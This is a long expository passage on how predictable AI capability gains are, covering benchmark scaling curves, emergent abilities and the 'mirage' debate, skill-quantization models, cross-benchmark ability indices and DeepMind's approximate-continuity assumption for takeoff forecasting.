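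Finnveden's 2023 update also changed the conversion to compute. The original four OOMs were based on a scaling law that developers have since abandoned. The update used the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, under which developers get the same performance with less compute. This switch brought the forecast closer even without the new scores. Finnveden now put 90% of the maximum about one OOM away and 95% about three. Each OOM yields more progress under the newer law, so the distances between benchmarks probably shrink as well.

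### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, tested this kind of forecast more systematically. Owen collected scores for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss and the compute an optimally trained model would need to reach that loss, then fitted S-curves to the weaker models' scores and used them to predict the stronger models' scores.

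The aggregates were BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult text tasks, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects. Predictions across one OOM were off by six percentage points on average, and the errors grew with distance. The method also needed models that already scored somewhat above chance, because a steep rise is hard to predict from scores near chance. Owen's best guess was that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, roughly the human level, at 6 × 10^25 operations, with a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10^26. Those figures are almost an OOM apart, so even a well-behaved aggregate left about that much uncertainty in the compute needed to reach a given score.

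Scores on single tasks were harder to predict. More than half of the predictions came within 10%, but some missed by far more, especially on multiple-choice tasks. A multiple-choice score depends on whether the model assigns the right answer a higher probability than each wrong one. A better model may raise the probability of the right answer but raise that of a tempting wrong answer above it, so its score falls even though it has learned something.

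A 2022 post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, had found much less predictability. It compared each task's improvement from a small to a medium-sized model with its improvement from the medium-sized model to a large one. For DeepMind's Gopher, the correlation was about zero on both BIG-bench and MMLU. For PaLM, gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters accounted for only 4% of the variation in gains from 62 to 540 billion.

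Commenters blamed noise, since many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. But according to the post, pure noise would make the correlation negative, because a lucky score on the medium-sized model inflates the first gain and shrinks the second. Noise and real differences between tasks could still cancel out, but it would be odd if they did so every time.

S-curves offer a better explanation. For example, three models might be spaced 1.6 OOMs apart, about the distance from the 7-billion-parameter Gopher to the 280-billion one, and each task might need one OOM to go from 20% to 80%. A task with its midpoint halfway between the first two models gains 80 points and then 10, while one with its midpoint halfway between the last two gains 10 and then 80. A task centered on the middle model gains 49 points both times, and one that is far too hard for all three models gains nothing either time.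 In a mixture of such tasks, the correlation between successive gains can easily be near zero even though every task follows its curve perfectly. The post's result therefore shows that recent momentum is a bad predictor, which is a narrower claim than the post's title suggests. A forecaster needs to know where a task is on its curve, and two or three models are too few to determine that.

### Why averages are easier to predict

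Aggregates beat single tasks because many of the errors cancel. If forecasts for n tasks each miss by a typical amount s, and the misses on any two tasks have correlation r, the forecast for the average misses by about

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If predictions for 25 tasks each typically miss by 15 points and their errors are uncorrelated, the predicted average is typically off by only 3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is off by about 7 points, and adding more tasks can't bring that below 6.7 because errors shared by all tasks don't cancel. For instance, a wrong estimate of a model's effective compute pushes every prediction in the same direction.

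An error shared by all the estimated midpoints shifts them together, so the forecaster gets the date of takeoff wrong but may still get its length right. Separate errors make abilities look more spread out than they are. If the true midpoints have a standard deviation of one OOM, and each estimate has an independent error of the same size, the estimates will have a standard deviation of about 1.4 OOMs. The gap between the first and last of Finnveden's 11 categories is especially likely to be overestimated, because the highest and lowest entries in a noisy list tend to have the largest errors.

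An accurate average also does not show the order in which abilities arrive. If two tasks have equal slopes and swap midpoints, the average curve stays the same. Ten such tasks could arrive in any of 3.6 million orders and produce the same average curve. The order does not change the distance from the first task to the last, but it may affect how fast AI covers that distance, since AI that learns to do AI research early could speed up later progress.

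### Tasks that do not follow the curve

The argument so far assumes that each task's score follows a regular curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study for the simplest such pattern, in which the score is a linear function of loss after a standard transformation. Only 18 tasks (39%) fit closely. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret, or rose suddenly.

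The 39% includes only tasks whose scores fit a straight line, so a task that takes off along a perfect S-curve counts as a failure. Forecasters who fit S-curves might do better, but Lourie and colleagues think these curves are also hard to extrapolate, and Owen's difficulty predicting steep rises supports their view.

The other findings make it harder to treat a midpoint as a fixed property of a task. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, and three behaved quite differently in the two teams' results. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one team's scores rose and fell while the other's rose steadily. The first team had offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of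 loss.

The text used to measure loss also mattered. On HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, models trained on two web collections followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured it on program code, one collection looked much better than the other. On another benchmark, switching from web text to code reversed which collection looked better. A statement such as "models learn this task at a loss of 2.0" therefore holds for a particular mix of training data and a particular text for measuring loss.

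Some of this irregularity may come from testing weak models on tasks that are too hard for them. The models in one of the two studies had at most a billion parameters, and when scores are near chance, even a regular curve looks like noise. But early warning of a new ability would have to come from those near-chance scores.

### More flexible curves

One response is to let the curve bend. A broken neural scaling law joins several power laws, which are straight lines on a chart with two logarithmic axes, by smooth bends called breaks. With one break it reads

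y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the error rate, x is compute and a is the error that no amount of compute removes. Well below x = d, the removable error shrinks in proportion to x^(−c₀). Well above it, the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁), so a large c₁ means that progress speeds up sharply. The constant f determines how gradual the change is.

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the formula so that model size, data and training time can all vary at once, and allow for cases where more of something makes a model worse. They compared the new formula's extrapolations with those of older formulas and simplified versions of their own. The full version predicted held-out results best on 14 of 23 image-recognition tasks and 8 of 9 language measures, and the older formulas came first on none. In the language test that varied model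 size, training time and data together, its typical error was one-eighth that of the best older formula.

A flexible formula does not help predict a break that lies far beyond the data. Take c₁ = 0.5 and f = 0.25 in the formula above. At a tenth of the compute where the break occurs, the last factor changes the removable error by about a thousandth of a percent, which no experiment would detect. At ten times the compute where the break occurs, the same factor cuts the removable error by more than two-thirds. A forecaster whose data end at a tenth of the break's compute could set c₁ to almost anything and fit the data equally well.

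Caballero and colleagues explored this limit with a small network trained to determine whether the number of ones in four hidden positions of a 40-digit binary string was odd or even. Such a network makes no visible progress for its first few hundred training steps. Their formula still predicted the later improvement, but each data point averaged more than 100 training runs. Averaging that many runs can reveal a faint early bend, though nobody trains a frontier model 100 times to look for one. Even in a simulation without noise, the prediction worked only if the data came close enough to the break.

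Hu and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict scores without a fixed formula, using data from 144 training runs with 66 tasks each. Given the first 20% of a new run's scores, it forecasts the rest, with a range for each forecast. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. Logistic and broken scaling laws had errors about four times as large on model families new to all the methods as on repeats of familiar runs. The neural network had smaller errors than either law in both cases. Broken laws did worse than logistic ones on six of the ten benchmarks for which the paper lists both.

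Going from 20% of a training run to the end is a fivefold increase in compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Predicting scores over that range helps a developer decide whether to continue a run, but a takeoff forecast has to extrapolate over several times as many orders of magnitude. The predictor can also handle tasks it wasn't trained on, but it still needs the model's early scores on them.

### What smooth loss can and cannot predict

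Yudkowsky's complaint about OpenAI's loss chart is part of an older objection that a smooth loss curve describes the text models learn to predict and gives no information about which abilities will appear when.

A model could gain an ability suddenly without noticeably changing the loss curve. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives these answers rises from 10% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.00022. For a model with GPT-4's loss of about 0.91, that is a drop of about 0.02%.

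The same calculation limits the objection. If abilities that together governed a tenth of all tokens improved this much at once, average loss would fall by 0.22, an obvious drop. A smooth curve is therefore some evidence against all the abilities needed to predict text improving suddenly together. It is much weaker evidence against sudden improvement in skills that are valuable but rare in text, such as chip design.

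Loss does carry some information about abilities. Several studies that Lourie and colleagues review found that models with the same loss tend to get the same scores, even when they differ in size or in the number of tokens they trained on. Finnveden's and Owen's forecasts of average scores relied on this link and were reasonably accurate. But the link comes from test scores, and nobody could have derived it from the loss curve alone. Once some scores exist, loss may add little to predictions for a particular task. Hu and colleagues tested their predictor with average loss and without it, and the version without it was more accurate on eight of the ten benchmarks.

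The objection mostly fails for abilities that models already show in part, because a forecaster can fit a curve to the scores. It holds for emergent abilities, on which models score near chance until they reach a certain size, and for work that no benchmark covers. In 2020, much of what GPT-3 lacked compared with AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks fell into those two categories.

Reinforcement learning has since weakened the link between loss and scores. GPT-4o and o3 have the same pretraining loss, but a curve fitted to models trained without reinforcement learning would have predicted that o3's scores required a much lower loss, and so a much larger pretraining budget. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so it has probably moved the midpoints of those tasks further than the midpoints of other tasks. This shift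 would change both the spread between midpoints and the dates when models reach them.

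## Experiments on sudden gains in single tasks

Forecasts from pretraining were least accurate for abilities that small models almost entirely lack. If many abilities develop this way, AI could gain them with little warning. But the length of takeoff depends on whether these abilities improve at about the same scale.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collects dozens of examples. One is a BIG-bench arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but at about 10^23.

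Another example was Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. PaLM later beat chance without that redesign when trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, so the flat scores had misled GPT-3's developers.

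### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that all L tokens are right is p^L. When p rises from 50% to 80%, the chance of a perfect ten-token answer rises only from 0.1% to 11%. A further rise in p to 95%, half as large as the first, raises that chance to 60%.

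"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tests whether sudden gains result from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Scoring the same answers by the number of wrong tokens turned the sudden rise into a steady improvement. With more test problems, even the smallest models got some answers completely right, so their earlier scores of zero came partly from having too few questions. The paper also produces "emergent" abilities in image models by scoring them more harshly, for instance by giving credit only if a model classified every image in a set correctly.

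More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple choice. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks used those scores. The GPT-3 experiment also tested only four models, too few to show the exact shape of a curve, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

Schaeffer and colleagues' formula does explain one of the best-known jumps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. If each answer consists of three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of those figures, or 22%, 43% and 93%. The log-odds of getting a digit right then rise by about 3.0 per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and 2.5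 between the last two. This calculation is rough, since some sums have four digits and GPT-3 does not write numbers one digit at a time, but the jump from 8% to 80% does not require any acceleration in the underlying skill.

All-or-nothing scoring also changes when an ability seems to arrive. Suppose p follows a logistic curve with slope k. The accuracy of ten-token answers then rises from 10% to 90% over 3.2/k, against 4.4/k for a single token, so the curve is only somewhat steeper. The midpoint moves much more, coming 2.6/k later for ten tokens and 5.0/k later for 100 tokens. If k is 2.8 per OOM, as in the earlier worked example, the delays are 0.9 and 1.8 OOMs. Success on tasks that need answers of different lengths can therefore arrive far apart, even if models learn the individual steps at the same time.

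### When partial credit is not enough

Jason Wei replied that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). This is a good reply for much paid work, since one wrong digit makes an invoice wrong and one wrong line can stop a program from running. For such work, a score that gives no credit for partly correct answers is closer to what takeoff forecasters need to predict.

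Gentler scores are still useful for forecasting because they start to improve earlier. A forecaster can extrapolate the accuracy of each step and convert it into the accuracy of whole answers, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecaster predicts 93% accuracy per token and the true figure turns out to be 95%, the predicted accuracy on ten-token answers is 48%, while the true accuracy is 60%. Quanta also quotes the computer scientist Tianshi Li, who objects that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when.

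Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities in larger models, but the paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

Some tasks also show sharp jumps when answers can earn partial credit. The 2025 survey lists modular arithmetic, a task about chemical elements, French–English translation and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet as examples. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss and found that even the probability of the correct choice improved only once loss fell below a threshold.

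The same study raises a problem with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower scores are better. On a four-choice question, a model that guesses at random with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second model's score is half as high, even though it is no better at picking the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when measured with the Brier score, so some of the smooth progress they found may have come from models becoming less overconfident.

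### Opposite trends within a benchmark

A benchmark score can also stay flat because models are getting better at some questions and worse at others. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks where scores are known to jump, including MMLU. They sorted each task's questions by how well models below the jump did on them, then tracked easy and hard questions separately.

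As training compute grew, models got worse and then better on the hardest questions. On the easiest questions, they got better, then worse, then better again. The two trends roughly canceled at first, so the overall score barely moved. It began to rise sharply at about the point where models started improving again on the easy questions, and after that they improved on both easy and hard questions.

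One hard question is where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat doesn't flow. Models trained with fewer than about 3 × 10^22 operations gave an average probability of 29% to an option that would be correct without the "doesn't", and only 18% to the right answer. A somewhat better model may do worse on such a question because it has learned the physics but not how to handle the negation. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest that medium-sized models overfit, picking up accidental patterns in their training data, and that larger models overcome this.

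Wu and Lo used the pattern to forecast the jumps. Using only models below the jump, they fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to the easiest third of the questions and a quadratic to the hardest third. They then averaged the two extrapolations and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while an ordinary S-curve fitted to overall accuracy missed it. On arithmetic, the S-curve gave a decent forecast but missed the acceleration.

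This was an easier test than a real forecast, because Wu and Lo found the jump by looking at models on both sides of it and chose polynomials to fit the shapes they had seen. A forecaster without that knowledge would have little reason to trust a fifth-degree polynomial beyond the data. Some of the recovery on hard questions may also be regression to the mean, since other models will tend to do better on questions that one set of models did unusually badly on. The more durable lesson is that a flat average can hide changes in performance, and separating questions by difficulty can reveal them before the jump.

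### Skills learned one at a time

A different theory assumes that models learn individual skills abruptly and that only their combined effect is smooth. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues suppose that a model learns discrete skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. It either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. The kth most common skill helps to predict a share of tokens proportional to

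p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

With α = 0.4, the second skill is useful 38% as often as the first, and the hundredth only 0.16% as often.

Suppose each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. Once a model has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills it lacks:

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ... ≈ constant × n^(−α)

This is a power law, like the scaling laws for loss. The nth skill removes about α/n of the remaining loss, which is 4% for the tenth skill and 0.04% for the thousandth. The steps soon become too small to see on a chart, even though the model learns each skill all at once.

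The frequencies also determine how far apart the skills arrive. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn any skill, a skill that is ten times rarer requires ten times as much data, or one OOM more. The data needed for the kth skill therefore grows as k^(α+1). With α = 0.4, the first two skills are 0.42 OOMs apart, but the 100th and 101st are 0.006 OOMs apart.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 odd-or-even puzzles like those Caballero and colleagues used. They made some puzzles much more common than others, following the power law. Networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and total loss fell smoothly as predicted.

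The results on real text were less clear. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This could mean that most tokens depend on several skills, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that learning could also simply be gradual. They tried to measure how common different skills are and found an exponent of 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this result is compatible with the theory but not strong evidence for it.

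Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, solved the mathematics for a simplified network that learns the same kind of puzzle. After training time T, the network has learned a fraction R of skill k:

R = 1/(1 + A × exp(−c × p_k × T))

A is large if the network starts with almost none of the skill, and c sets the speed of learning. Because p_k and T appear only as a product, every skill has the same curve on a logarithmic time axis, shifted to the right if the skill is rarer. This would explain why tasks might share a slope but have different midpoints. If a network starts with 0.1% of each skill, it goes from 10% to 90% of any skill in less than a doubling of training time. With α = 0.6, it takes three times as long to reach the second skill as the first, so the network learns the early skills abruptly but at widely separated times.

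Nam and colleagues adjusted one constant to fit a network learning a single puzzle, then predicted when a network with five puzzles would learn each of them. The predictions closely matched when each rise began, but the network took longer than predicted to finish learning. The time a transformer took to learn the kth skill also grew as k^(α+1). But the five puzzles were unrelated, whereas many skills in human work build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time. The Domino model seems to agree better with published scaling exponents, although it also fails in some cases. If it is right, later skills arrive even closer together on a logarithmic time axis.

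### Luck between training runs

Most scaling charts show one training run per model size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which affects a network's starting values and the order of its training data.

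At many sizes, the runs split into one group that did well and another that did badly. As size increased, the most common result jumped, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score based on loss. Success did begin suddenly, since no run succeeded below a certain size and some did just above it, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

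The researchers found a similar split in real language models. They reset the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs failed even to answer in the right format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% they all learned the format. A model three times as large learned it reliably at 10%. Developers can therefore shift an ability's midpoint by changing the training data, without making the model larger.

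*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training, using ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers it had already seen once. The probability of the correct next number stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model. The jump came at different times in different runs, earlier on average in larger models, and some of the smallest models never showed it.

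The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on, a selection made by a mechanism called attention. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is direct evidence that some jumps are real changes inside the model, because the probability of a single token involves no all-or-nothing scoring. However, the tasks were elementary, and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

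These experiments weaken the idea that each ability has a fixed threshold. A midpoint estimated from one run depends partly on chance, and if chance affects each ability separately, it spreads out the points at which abilities appear. A developer who trains only one very large model may still see a sudden gain where the average over many runs would have risen gradually.

### Whether the jumps coincide

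Wei and colleagues list the training compute at which 22 abilities first appeared, including prompting and training techniques that help only large models. Fifteen of the 22 first appeared between 1.3 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^23 operations, a range of less than 0.6 orders of magnitude. This looks like strong evidence that abilities appear together.

Most of the clustering probably comes from which models were available to test. At least ten of the 15 abilities appeared in the largest model of their family. The two largest GPT-3 models took 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, a gap of 1.1 OOMs, and an ability that would first appear anywhere between them is listed at the higher figure. The list also leaves out abilities that no model had yet shown, and on dozens of BIG-bench tasks even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still scored at chance. The full list spans 4.4 OOMs, from eight-digit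 addition with written-out working, which small models could do after special training, to Word in Context.

The quantization model gives another way to estimate the spacing. Suppose the economy needs 1,000 equally important skills, whose frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4. Going from the 200th skill to the 1,000th takes 5^1.4 times as much data, or about one OOM. The network also has to grow to hold the extra skills, so compute increases by a factor of 5^2.4, or about 1.7 OOMs, if resources are divided optimally in Nam and colleagues' model. Going from the first skill to the 200th would take 5.5 OOMs of compute. In this example, AI acquires most of the skills in a fairly short final stretch, although nothing makes them arrive simultaneously.

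The result depends heavily on the assumption that the 1,000 skills are the most common ones in the training text. If valuable work requires some skills 1,000 times rarer than others, models need 1,000 times as much data to learn the rarer ones, unless developers add examples of them.

If compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year, jumps spread evenly over 4.4 OOMs would take more than seven years to arrive, even if each one were instantaneous. Experiments on single tasks show that sudden gains can be real, but not how closely those gains cluster across paid work.

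## Comparisons across models on a single ability scale

Measuring how closely abilities cluster requires data from many tasks. Several research teams have pooled the published scores of dozens or even thousands of AI models. Some teams estimate both each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, which puts the midpoints of different benchmarks on one axis.

### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

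A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. The first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, although the second was much better than the first. Recent models get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older set of pronoun puzzles. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join such tests into one long scale by way of the models that took several of them. Their equation is

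score = logistic(α × (C − D))

C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (or midpoint), and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter model of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of exam questions.

C is the only parameter the benchmarks share. Each has its own D and its own slope, α. The slope is weak evidence of how abruptly models learn, because a benchmark averages over many questions and α mostly reflects how widely their difficulties vary.

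Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three scores or fewer. The fit starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1. A standard least-squares routine adjusts these values to reduce the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each.

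The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, the typical errors are about 13 and 11 points. That is accurate enough to tell one generation of models from the next, but not to rank two models released in the same month. These scores were also used in the fit. In a harder test, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between C and the logarithm of METR's time horizon on about 60% of the models and got an R² of 0.85 on the rest. The median for individual benchmarks was 0.62.

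They concede that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. Their benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning and leave out much economically useful work. They also expect the fit to overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model is still on the flat, lower part of the curve. This is a problem for takeoff forecasters, who most want to know how far away the hardest tasks are.

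Epoch AI, where Ho works, publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 instead of 2.65. Epoch AI says the current fit covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, some of them built from paid work. The fit uses each model's best score across settings and corrects for lucky guesses and known errors in the tests, such as those that affected 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers. METR's time horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks, so they are no longer an independent check.

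To convert distances on this scale into compute, Ho and colleagues compared models within three families of Meta's LLaMA, each family trained with a single recipe. Ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of C on average, with a range of 0.28 to 0.46 across the families. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, or about 2.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute, with a range of 2.3 to 3.8 across the families. A one-unit difference in difficulty between two benchmarks corresponds to a similar difference in compute.

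Benchmarks are pitched at the models of the day, as Finnveden noted, so their difficulty rises with release date. The range of fitted difficulties, from WinoGrande to FrontierMath, therefore partly reflects how many years people have been writing benchmarks, which makes it a poor measure of the spread of human abilities.

### How many abilities the scores contain

Ho and colleagues assumed a single ability, whereas Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used data to estimate the number of abilities in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which test general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most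 across models, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

The first component, roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Ruan and colleagues cite similar results from other collections of benchmarks, including one in which three factors accounted for 82% of the variation.

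They connect these components to compute and to new tasks in two steps:

S ≈ θ × log F + ν

log-odds of success on a task ≈ β · S + c

F is training compute and S is the model's list of three component scores. The constants θ and ν are specific to a model family (models of different sizes built to the same recipe), and β and c are specific to a task. In this account, families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into the same few abilities. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

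The scheme also predicted the performance of stronger models well. Fitted only to models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it predicted how larger models would do on several tasks known for sudden gains. Fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, it predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of multi-step work with tools. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that such laws predict scores more accurately than laws based on compute or model size. Part of the advantage is that a single family offers only three to five sizes, and pooling families fills the gaps between them, so some apparent jumps become ordinary S-curves.

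The first component explains 80% of the variance, but particular models can still differ greatly in ways it doesn't capture. The 77 models range from very small to very large, so size accounts for most of the differences among them. Two models that used similar amounts of compute with similar efficiency score nearly the same on the first component, so which one is better at a given job depends on the other 20%.

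### What a compute budget can buy

Pretrained models are raw material, and developers improve them a great deal before release. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what score a developer can reach with a given pretraining budget after that further training. They used about 5,000 existing models and tested some 2,000 more. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed, and fitted an S-curve to this limit:

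limit = y₀ + L × logistic(a + b × log₁₀ F)

Here y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. At 10^24 operations, the limit was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curve to one period's models and checked how many of the next period's models beat it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. Too many newer models beat the old curve on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on instruction following. Developers had evidently learned to get higher mathematics scores from the same pretraining compute, without a comparable gain on the other four benchmarks.

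If so, the distance in compute between two benchmarks changes from year to year. The midpoint for hard mathematics moved toward smaller compute budgets, while the midpoints for general knowledge and science questions stayed roughly where they were. The stability of those four is limited evidence, because each check extended only about three months ahead. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a curve moves by about 0.12 orders of magnitude in three months, which would be hard to see among thousands of scattered scores.

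### DeepMind's argument for continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on results like these. One of its core assumptions is "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability rises fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort. If that holds, a developer can test safeguards on today's models and extend them before more capable models arrive. The plan allows for sudden gains if they are rare, do not take a model from incapable to reliable in one step, and stay confined to narrow skills.

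Sudden leaps have historically been rare in technologies that many people are working to improve, because the work splits into many subproblems and a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. In AI, the evidence for smooth progress comes from performance averaged across tasks. Ruan and colleagues found that the first principal component of benchmark scores rises smoothly over five orders of magnitude of compute across many model families. A 2024 study predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train that model.

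The plan's literature search found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% on a single task in one step. The two it describes are GPT-3 on a set of math word problems and GPT-4 on a puzzle about judging decisions in hindsight. In both cases, the better model used roughly ten or more times as much compute as the one before it, and developers seldom increase compute that much in one step.

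Averages are the right evidence for this claim because a smooth average, like a smooth loss curve, is compatible with many separate jumps but not with a broad one. However, eight benchmarks, or 17, provide little evidence about a skill that none of them tests.

The plan concedes that most studies of scale hold fixed the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, so they would miss a jump from better software. If outsiders discovered such an improvement, models already in public use could suddenly become more capable. The plan also doubts that gentler scoring restores the case for continuity, for much the same reason that Jason Wei gave.

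DeepMind explicitly limits its assumption to inputs and excludes calendar time. If the first component rises in a straight line over five orders of magnitude (OOMs) of input, that rise takes more than eight years at 0.6 OOMs a year and 20 months at 3 OOMs a year. DeepMind expects that automated AI research could produce the faster rate without a break in the line. The argument therefore applies only to fast takeoffs that involve a jump.

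### Evidence for separate abilities

In Ho and colleagues' equation, the score on every benchmark rises with a model's ability, C, whatever the benchmark's slope. A more able model should therefore beat a less able one on every benchmark, apart from noise. This prediction is easy to check, and cases where the less able model wins by more than noise would explain are evidence against the idea that a single ability determines the scores.

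Some models' benchmark scores differ from what a single ability scale predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on nearly the same data and named the second component "Claudiness", which combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

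The pattern has continued in the current generation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

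These reversals are real but small. A three-point lead is about a fifth of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra on the index. The reversals matter even less for takeoff, because takeoff depends on when some AI can do a task, and employers can use one company's model for programming and another's for mathematics. Across tasks, the best available scores will therefore be slightly higher than any single model's.

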